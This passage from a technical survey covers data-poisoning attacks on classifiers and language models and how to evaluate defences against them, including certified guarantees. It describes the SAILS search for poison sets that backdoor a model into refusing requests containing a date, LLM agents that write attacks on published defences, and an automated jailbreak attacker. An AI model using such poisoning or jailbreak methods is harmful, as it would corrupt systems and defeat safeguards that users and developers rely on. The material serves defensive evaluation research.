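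In one experiment, an attacker tried to teach the model to refuse any request that contained a certain date. The attacker chose 4 poisoned examples from a pool of 900 and added them to 200 clean ones. Random sets of four succeeded 4% of the time on average, and the best of 1,500 random sets succeeded 39% of the time. With the same number of training runs, a search method called SAILS reached 72%.

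SAILS trains a small language model to predict from the text of a poison set how well the set will work. The predictor's first training data are 500 random sets that the attacker has tested by fine-tuning the victim model on each one. In each round, the predictor scores 500,000 new sets. The attacker tests ten of them, mostly from the top of the ranking, and adds the results to the predictor's training data. Because the predictor can be wrong, the attacker keeps the set that did best when tested on the victim model.

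Scoring whole sets matters because the effect of a poisoned example depends on the others in the set. In the refusal experiment, a search that added one example at a time had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the single best example had a success rate of 0%. Ranking examples individually would miss such combinations, just as a one-at-a-time search missed the best flips on the twenty points.

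The whole search took about 76 GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics processor) for one small experiment. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that such a search costs roughly $75 to $150. An attacker could easily afford that, so a security claim based on random poison assumes an attacker who makes unusually little effort. They tested added examples, not label flips, and did not test any defences, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain after data filtering.

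### Averages that hide the easy targets

Researchers usually test targeted poisoning on many random targets and report the average. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the individual results behind one such average in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* Their attack makes small changes to 1% of the training images so that the classifier gives one test image a chosen wrong label. They tried it on 100 pictures of planes with each of the nine wrong labels, eight times for each combination of picture and label.

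The average success rate was 78.9%. For 58.7% of the combinations the attack worked all eight times, while for 17.4% it worked less than 40% of the time. A defender who protected every target except those on which the attack always worked would lower the average by 20 points, to 58.7%, but an attacker free to choose among the easy targets would succeed as often as before.

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting results on the hardest targets, which they call the worst case, meaning the worst case for the attacker. This is a good test of a claim that an attack works on everyone, but a claim that a defence protects everyone needs to be tested on the easiest targets.

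Evaluators can sometimes identify these targets before running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained clean classifiers many times and recorded how often they labelled each test image correctly during training. With a budget of 0.1%, attacks on dog pictures succeeded 66% of the time for the images clean classifiers most often got wrong, and 26% of the time for those they most often got right. At 1%, both figures were above 96%, so the method is most useful at small budgets. It did not work reliably on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

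### A check for each failure

Each of these errors has a check that an evaluator can run before publishing a result.

| How the result could mislead | Check |
|---|---|
| The attack ignores the defence | Run the whole defended procedure inside the search, and include the best baseline flips among the candidates |
| The search is too weak | Confirm that damage grows with the budget, then search longer and see whether it grows further |
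| The attack never worked in this set-up | Run it with the defence off |
| One run was lucky or unlucky | Repeat both the attack and the training with new random seeds |
| The poison evades detection but does nothing | Retrain, then measure test error or attack success |
| The defence throws away good data | Report clean accuracy, with and without an attack |
| The average hides easy targets | Report the spread across targets and the result for the easiest ones |
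| Readers imagine a stronger attacker | List what the attacker could not see, change or compute |

Dey and Islam also tried a trigger made of a small patch in one corner of the image. With the defence off, it succeeded only 32.4% of the time, although Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9% for a version with patches in all four corners. If Dey and Islam had tested only the defended classifier, they would have credited the defence with stopping attacks that were already failing. They drew no conclusions about defences from this trigger.

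A plateau in the security curve needs investigation. On Tiny-ImageNet, FLIP succeeded 56% of the time with 500 flips and 57% with 1,500. The classifier may resist further flips, or the attack's search may have run out of useful ones. The simplest way to find out is to try a different attack at the larger budget.

Small changes in training can also hide an attack, so testing new seeds is not always enough. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data, their chosen poison sets had 0% success under a training method that uses all the examples at every step. With the more common method, which uses a small random batch at each step, the success rate on the same data was as high as 71% on some seeds. A defender who tested only the first method would have concluded that more clean data removes the backdoor.

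Defences also differ greatly in how much good data they discard. To catch 90% of the flips in the truck attack, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, while the prototype audit deleted 69. These figures assume that the defender knows when to stop deleting, which a real defender would not.

Evaluators need to take as much care with rival defences as with attacks. Dey and Islam at first applied SPECTRE's deletions across the whole dataset, although its scores are comparable only within a class, and it appeared to find 23.3% of the flips in the dog-to-cat attack. Making the same number of deletions within the poisoned class raised the figure to 80.5%. They noticed the error, switched to equal deletions from every class, and confirmed their version by reproducing the published result on the truck attack.

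### Agents that write the attacks

Adaptive tests have taken a lot of work, mainly because an expert has to study each defence and design an attack on it. Language-model agents could take over some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents given a defence's paper and code can write a program that defeats it. It covers 75 defences against altered images, of which 24 are simplified versions from a teaching course and 51 are real research code.

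One agent broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the real ones. Another did best on the real defences, breaking 21%. Giving agents a published attack on the same defence did not help much. Research code is often badly documented, and the researchers got the code running for only 46 of 211 papers after a few hours' work on each.

These scores date from March 2025. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so 21% is an early baseline, not an estimate of what they can do now. Even then, agents broke about one real defence in five without an expert designing the attack, which qualifies Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

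Attackers can also automate the search for prompts that get past a language model's defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tests its defence with a second language model that writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt. This attacker needs no access to the target model's internals.

A trial of that kind takes one message and one reply, whereas testing a label-flip attack requires a training run. In the experiments by Dey and Islam, one run took about 56 minutes, so the 1,500 runs that SAILS used would take about 1,400 GPU-hours on their hardware. Having an agent write the attack code for free would not reduce that figure.

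Evaluators can save compute by reserving full training runs for promising candidates. Once the features are stored, the prototype audit scores all 50,000 images in less than a tenth of a second, so an attacker can quickly discard conspicuous sets of flips. Muhamed and colleagues trained their predictor on small experiments of about 3 minutes each, then used it to choose poison for full-scale training, which took about 40 minutes per run. After about ten full-scale runs, the refusal attack succeeded 80% of the time, compared with an average of 20% for random sets. The search took roughly 80 GPU-hours, whereas 1,500 full-scale runs would have taken 1,000.

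## Guarantees that cover every attack within the budget

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a certain amount of damage. It covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, whereas an agent that writes attacks easily still tests only the ones it writes. Researchers have proved such bounds for several defences against flipped labels and other poisoning. Most of the proofs cover small budgets, and many require the defender to train in a particular way.

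### Bounding the damage from both sides

On the twenty points, the one-at-a-time search showed that four flips can cause an error of at least 20%, and the 2η argument caps the error at 40%. The exact worst case is 35% when ties go to the threshold nearest 10.5.

The damage done by a successful attack is a lower bound on the worst damage possible within the budget, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Stronger attacks can raise the lower bound, and better proofs can reduce the upper one. A failed attack changes neither. If the gap is wide, the attack is weak, the proof is loose, or both, and an evaluator can't determine which from the two bounds alone.

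### One algorithm for a bound and an attack

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to compute both numbers together for a defender who filters the training data and then trains an SVM. The attacker knows the filter and the clean data, and adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones. Let C be the clean data, P the poison, F the set of examples the filter accepts, and L(θ; S) the total loss of a classifier with weights θ on the examples in S.

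The quantity of interest is the loss on future data after the worst attack. Steinhardt and colleagues replace it with the loss on the clean training data, and then with the loss on the clean and poisoned data together, which can only be larger. This gives the minimax loss:

M = the maximum over P in F of [the minimum over θ of L(θ; C ∪ P)/n]

The attacker picks the poison first and the learner then fits it as well as possible. Finding the best poison directly is hard, so the next step reverses the order and lets the attacker choose after seeing the weights. This can only help the attacker, so the result is still an upper bound. It is also much easier to compute, because the best poison against fixed weights is εn copies of whichever allowed example has the highest loss. For any weights θ, therefore,

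M ≤ U(θ) = L(θ; C)/n + ε × (the highest loss of any allowed example under θ)

Every choice of weights θ gives a valid upper bound, and the algorithm searches for weights that make it small. It runs the older version of the min-max attack, adding the worst-fitting allowed example in each of εn rounds and adjusting the weights to reduce U. The smallest U it finds is the upper bound on M. The examples it adds form a real attack, so the loss they cause is a lower bound on M. For a fixed filter and a convex loss, such as the SVM's, the two bounds converge as the dataset grows.

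A bound on loss is also a bound on error, because an SVM's loss is at least 1 on every example it gets wrong. An average loss of 0.07 therefore means an error of at most 7%.

The bound on future error is approximate because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, which requires a large enough dataset and enough regularisation. The second is that discarding clean outliers makes little difference to the classifier, since the calculation assumes that the defender trains on all the clean data. The second assumption is substantial when the filter is aggressive, and Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of a filter that discards 30% of the data. They recommend using the method to compare defences at the design stage, because it needs clean data that a deployed system would not have.

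### Filters the attacker can and cannot move

Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that combines the class-centre and slab rules. In the first version, the filter uses the true centre of each class, so poison cannot affect it. On MNIST-1-7, the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, they let the attacker add 30% poison, or about 3,900 images, to a clean set of 13,007. The certified error was 7%, and none of the attacks they tried pushed the actual error above 4%. On Dogfish, the pictures of dogs and fish, the certified error was 10%.

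A real defender does not know the true centres and must estimate them from the data it receives. When the filter computed its centres from the poisoned data, the same amount of poison raised the error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%, and on Dogfish from 1% to 22%. The attacker placed most of the poison at one location, which pulled a class centre towards it and turned the line along which the slab rule measures distance. The filter then accepted examples far outside the region it would have allowed on clean data.

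The 7% certificate therefore applies to a filter that nobody can build exactly. A company could come close by computing the centres from a few hundred examples that its own staff had checked and never updating the centres from outside data. The method can bound the loss under any filter fixed in this way. It also gives some reassurance about the movable filter at small budgets, since the worst training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12 with up to 5% poison.

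Some datasets are easy to attack even when the poison cannot shift the filter. On the IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% against the filter with the true centres. The reviews use nearly 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so the attacker has many ways to make poison that passes the filter. Later attacks on similar filters raised the error to 29% with the same budget.

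The gap between the bound and the attack was also wide on text, partly because the bound allows fractional word counts and the attack has to round them.

### One label, one vote

A different kind of certificate applies to individual predictions and needs no assumption about how the data are distributed. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training labels among k models, trains each separately, and has them vote on every test item. If each label reaches only one model, a flipped label can change only one vote.

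Suppose the winning class has a votes and another class has b. In the worst case, each flip takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the rival, so after r flips the count is a − r to b + r. The winner's lead shrinks by two per flip. The prediction cannot change as long as

r ≤ (a − b − t)/2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie goes to the rival and 0 if it goes to the winner. With more than two classes, the defender repeats the calculation for every rival and keeps the smallest answer.

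If 250 models vote 180 to 70 and ties go to the runner-up, the formula gives (180 − 70 − 1)/2 = 54.5, so the prediction is safe against 54 flips. After 54 flips the count would be 126 to 124, and a fifty-fifth would produce a tie at 125, which the runner-up wins. If ties went to the winner, the certificate would cover 55 flips.

The defender can compute this certificate from labels that may already be poisoned. If the vote is 180 to 70 and at most 54 of the labels are false, training on the correct labels would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the models might have been wrong with clean labels too. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test items for which the classifier's answer is right and no attack within the budget can change it.

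The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for label flips. The fourth column is the number of flips at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy | Flips at 50% certified accuracy | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 90.9% | 25 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 90.3% | 124 | 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 0.78% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.6% | 485 | 0.81% |
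| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 | 1.08% |
| German traffic signs | 400 | 95.8% | 176 | 0.45% |

Even a unanimous vote of k models is safe against at most k/2 flips, so a large certificate needs many models. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, the median certificate of 124 flips is close to the limit of 125, so the models were nearly unanimous on half the test images. But adding models leaves fewer labels for each. With 1,000 models, each learns from only 50 labels and is right 75.8% of the time on its own. Voting makes up for most of the lost accuracy, and going from 50 models to 1,000 lowers clean accuracy by about two points.

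### What the models may share

A model that saw only 50 images would learn very little about pictures. Levine and Feizi avoid this problem by learning features from all 50,000 images, without using their labels, and giving the same features to every model. An attacker who only flips labels cannot change these features, so each flip still affects only one model.

The argument would fail if the features came from a network trained on the labels. Flipping one label could then slightly alter the features for all 1,000 models and change any number of their votes. The same applies to any other shared step that uses the labels, such as choosing the models' settings by their accuracy on the full training set.

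The guarantee also depends on the rule for dividing the labels. Levine and Feizi sort the images by their pixel values and assign them to the models in order, so an image goes to the same model whatever its label is. They also fix the order of the training data and the random seed for each model. Otherwise a model's vote could change even if none of its labels had changed.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the general principle in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. The models may share any data that the defender knows to be clean. The assignment of each item that the attacker might have changed can depend only on that item and the clean data.

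They apply this to graphs, where simple partitioning works badly because labels are scarce. On Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers, they labelled 40% of the papers. Divided among 281 models, these labels come to an average of four per model, fewer than the seven classes. Even with 80 models, the vote's clean accuracy was only about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model trained on all the labels. They therefore have each model predict labels for more of the graph, using its own labels and the clean links, and then train on those predictions as well. A false label can cause many false predictions, but only within one model.

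### Smoothing over random flips

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a certificate by deliberately adding noise to the training labels. In concept, the method makes many copies of the training set, flips each label in each copy with probability q, and trains a classifier on each copy. The defended learner gives the answer that most of these classifiers give.

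If every label already has a 30% chance of being wrong, a few more deliberate flips hardly change the mixture of training sets. They can therefore overturn only a fairly close vote. If a share p of the classifiers agree on a two-class prediction, it is safe against r flips as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))]

Putting some values into this formula shows how lopsided the vote has to be.

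| Share of classifiers that agree | Flips certified at q = 10% | Flips certified at q = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 4 |
| 99.9999% | 3 | 18 |

More noise gives a larger certificate for the same level of agreement, but it also makes the classifiers disagree more often. The best q therefore depends on the data. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that harder tasks needed less noise, and they used a q of only 0.01% on Dogfish. Their tighter version of the formula certifies about twice as many flips but takes more computing.

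Confirming 99.9999% agreement by sampling would require training far too many classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use a linear classifier fitted by least squares, whose score for a test item is a sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. They can therefore bound how often random label flips would change the answer, without training on noisy copies of the data, so the certificate has no sampling error.

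On Dogfish, with 1,800 training images, certified accuracy was 81.3% against 23 flips, or 1.3% of the labels. A simple attack with the same number of flips could change an undefended network's answer on more than 99% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, less than half of Levine and Feizi's 392. Clean accuracy on MNIST-1-7 was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

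Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own defence. Its accuracy under attack was fairly close to the certified accuracy, which is unusual for a certificate of this kind.

### Exact certificates

The voting and smoothing certificates may understate how robust a classifier is. A prediction certified for 54 flips might change at 55, or it might withstand 500. An exact certificate instead gives the smallest number of flips that would change the prediction.

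The exact method of Sabanayagam and colleagues does not change the learner, so certification does not reduce clean accuracy, but the method is practical only for small sets of labels. For finite-width neural networks, the certificate holds with high probability if the networks are wide enough.

One experiment measured the certified accuracy of several networks on a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers. Against one flipped label (a 5% budget), certified accuracy was 79.1% for the most robust graph network and 22.7% for an ordinary network that ignored the links between papers. These figures are exact, so the difference between the two networks is real. With looser certificates, one network could score higher merely because the proof suited it better.

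*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption of infinite width by writing every step of training into one large optimisation problem. Any set of flips the solver finds is a real attack, and the limit it has proved so far is a valid certificate even if the solver runs out of time.

For a linear classifier on 100 points arranged in two crescents, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only for budgets below six flips. At larger budgets it still gave a certificate, but with a gap. Each certificate holds only for one random seed and one order of the training data, so a defender who retrains with a new seed needs a new certificate.

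### Faster certificates in 2026

Mohgaonkar and colleagues made exact certification fast enough for CIFAR-10 by restricting the learner to an SVM with very strong regularisation. Every training example then has a coefficient of the same size, whatever the labels are. This reduces the classifier to a vote among the training labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to the test item.

Suppose six training examples contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −3 to the score for the predicted class. The total is 12, and the prediction changes if it falls below zero. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the largest lowers the total by 10, to 2. Flipping the next largest lowers it by 8, to −6. The prediction is therefore safe against any single flip, but not against two. Choosing the most harmful flip each time finds the best attack in this special case because the effects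 add up.

For a single wide network on CIFAR-10, this method gave non-trivial certified accuracy at budgets of up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. A vote among 1,000 models cannot certify anything beyond 500 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that clean accuracy remains competitive despite the strong regularisation.

They also use the method to improve voting certificates. Levine and Feizi have to assume that one flip can change any model's vote, because they treat the models as black boxes. Suppose every model in the 180-to-70 example needed at least three flips. Changing 55 votes would then take at least 165 flips, so the certificate would rise from 54 to 164.

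Models trained on more labels are harder to change, so this calculation reduces the need to divide the data finely. On CIFAR-10, with strongly regularised models, a vote among 10 models had a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. On MNIST, 12 models reached 356 flips, compared with 82 for 1,200 models. In some tests, a single model did better still. On MNIST-1-7, it had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best vote had a certified accuracy of zero.

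These medians count only the test images that the classifier gets right. Levine and Feizi's older figure of 392 for CIFAR-10 counts every test image and is still higher than both 219 and 173. They used a different kind of model in the vote, so the new calculation gives tighter certificates for a given set of models but not always the largest certificate on the dataset.

### Small budgets and one kind of tampering

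The certified budgets are small compared with those an evaluator might need, such as the 1% and 5% marked for the company with 200 annotators. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy has already fallen to 50% at a budget of 0.78%. This guarantees only that the error is at most 50%, whereas the 2η floor at that budget is about 1.6%. The actual worst-case error may be much lower than 50%, but the certificate does not prove this.

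An exception is MNIST-1-7, where a specialised version of Levine and Feizi's method had a certified accuracy of 95.5% against 5,952 label flips, or 46% of the labels. The features learned without labels probably separate the two digits almost completely, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which, but few practical tasks have classes this easy to separate.

A certificate for label flips also gives no protection if the attacker can add or alter examples. Adding one image to the CIFAR-10 training set would shift the position of every later image in the sorted list, and the shared features could no longer be trusted. Levine and Feizi have a separate method for general tampering, which trains each model only on its own images. With 50 models, its certified accuracy was 50% at nine added or removed images, and its clean accuracy was 70.2%. With the same number of models, the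 label-flip method had a certified accuracy of 50% at 25 flips and a clean accuracy of 90.9%. Changing a label counts as one removal and one addition, so the general certificate of nine covers only four flips.

Voting certificates can also apply to backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that they do so only if the trigger does not fool a classifier trained on clean data. This condition is needed because the certificate, which the defender computes for the input with the trigger on it, limits only the effect of the poison and not what the trigger can do by itself.

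Certificates for language models are at an early stage. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. A stability certificate gives the number of training examples an attacker must corrupt to change any token of the output, and a validity certificate gives the number needed to produce a particular harmful output. More than 90% of the validity certificates held at a budget of nine poisoned examples, which is too small to cover the 250-document backdoors.

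### A different worst attack for every prediction

Most of these certificates apply to one test item at a time and assume the attacker uses the whole budget on that item. A real attacker corrupts the training data once, and the same corrupted data determine every prediction. Adding up the separate certificates therefore exaggerates the total damage.

Suppose three models vote on three messages. Models 1 and 2 are right about message A, models 2 and 3 about message B, and models 1 and 3 about message C, so every message gets the correct label by two votes to one. An attacker can flip one training label and so control one model. They can make the classifier wrong about any one message by corrupting a model that is right about it, so no message has a certificate for even one flip, and certified accuracy is zero. But each model is right about only two messages, so no single attack can make the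 classifier wrong about all three.

A collective certificate bounds the damage one attack can do across the whole test set. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) derives one for bagging, a method in which each model trains on a random sample of the data, and finds that it gives a stronger guarantee than separate certificates. On the 20 labelled papers from Cora-ML, Sabanayagam and colleagues could not certify a single prediction of any graph network against four flips when they treated the predictions separately. With a collective certificate, they showed that more than 40% of the predictions would survive any one attack of that size.

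The two calculations can also rank classifiers differently. With two flips, the graph network with the highest certified accuracy in the separate calculation did not keep the most predictions in the collective calculation.

Calculating a separate guarantee for each item is appropriate when the attacker has a single target. Someone who wants a spam filter to block a rival's bid will use the whole budget on that message, and a collective guarantee that 90% of mail is safe would not show whether that bid is safe. Rosenfeld and colleagues make the same point about loans and parole, where each applicant needs their own guarantee. The collective certificate is relevant to claims about overall test error, but it takes more computing because every test item makes the problem larger. Sabanayagam and colleagues computed it on real graphs for random samples of 50 items.
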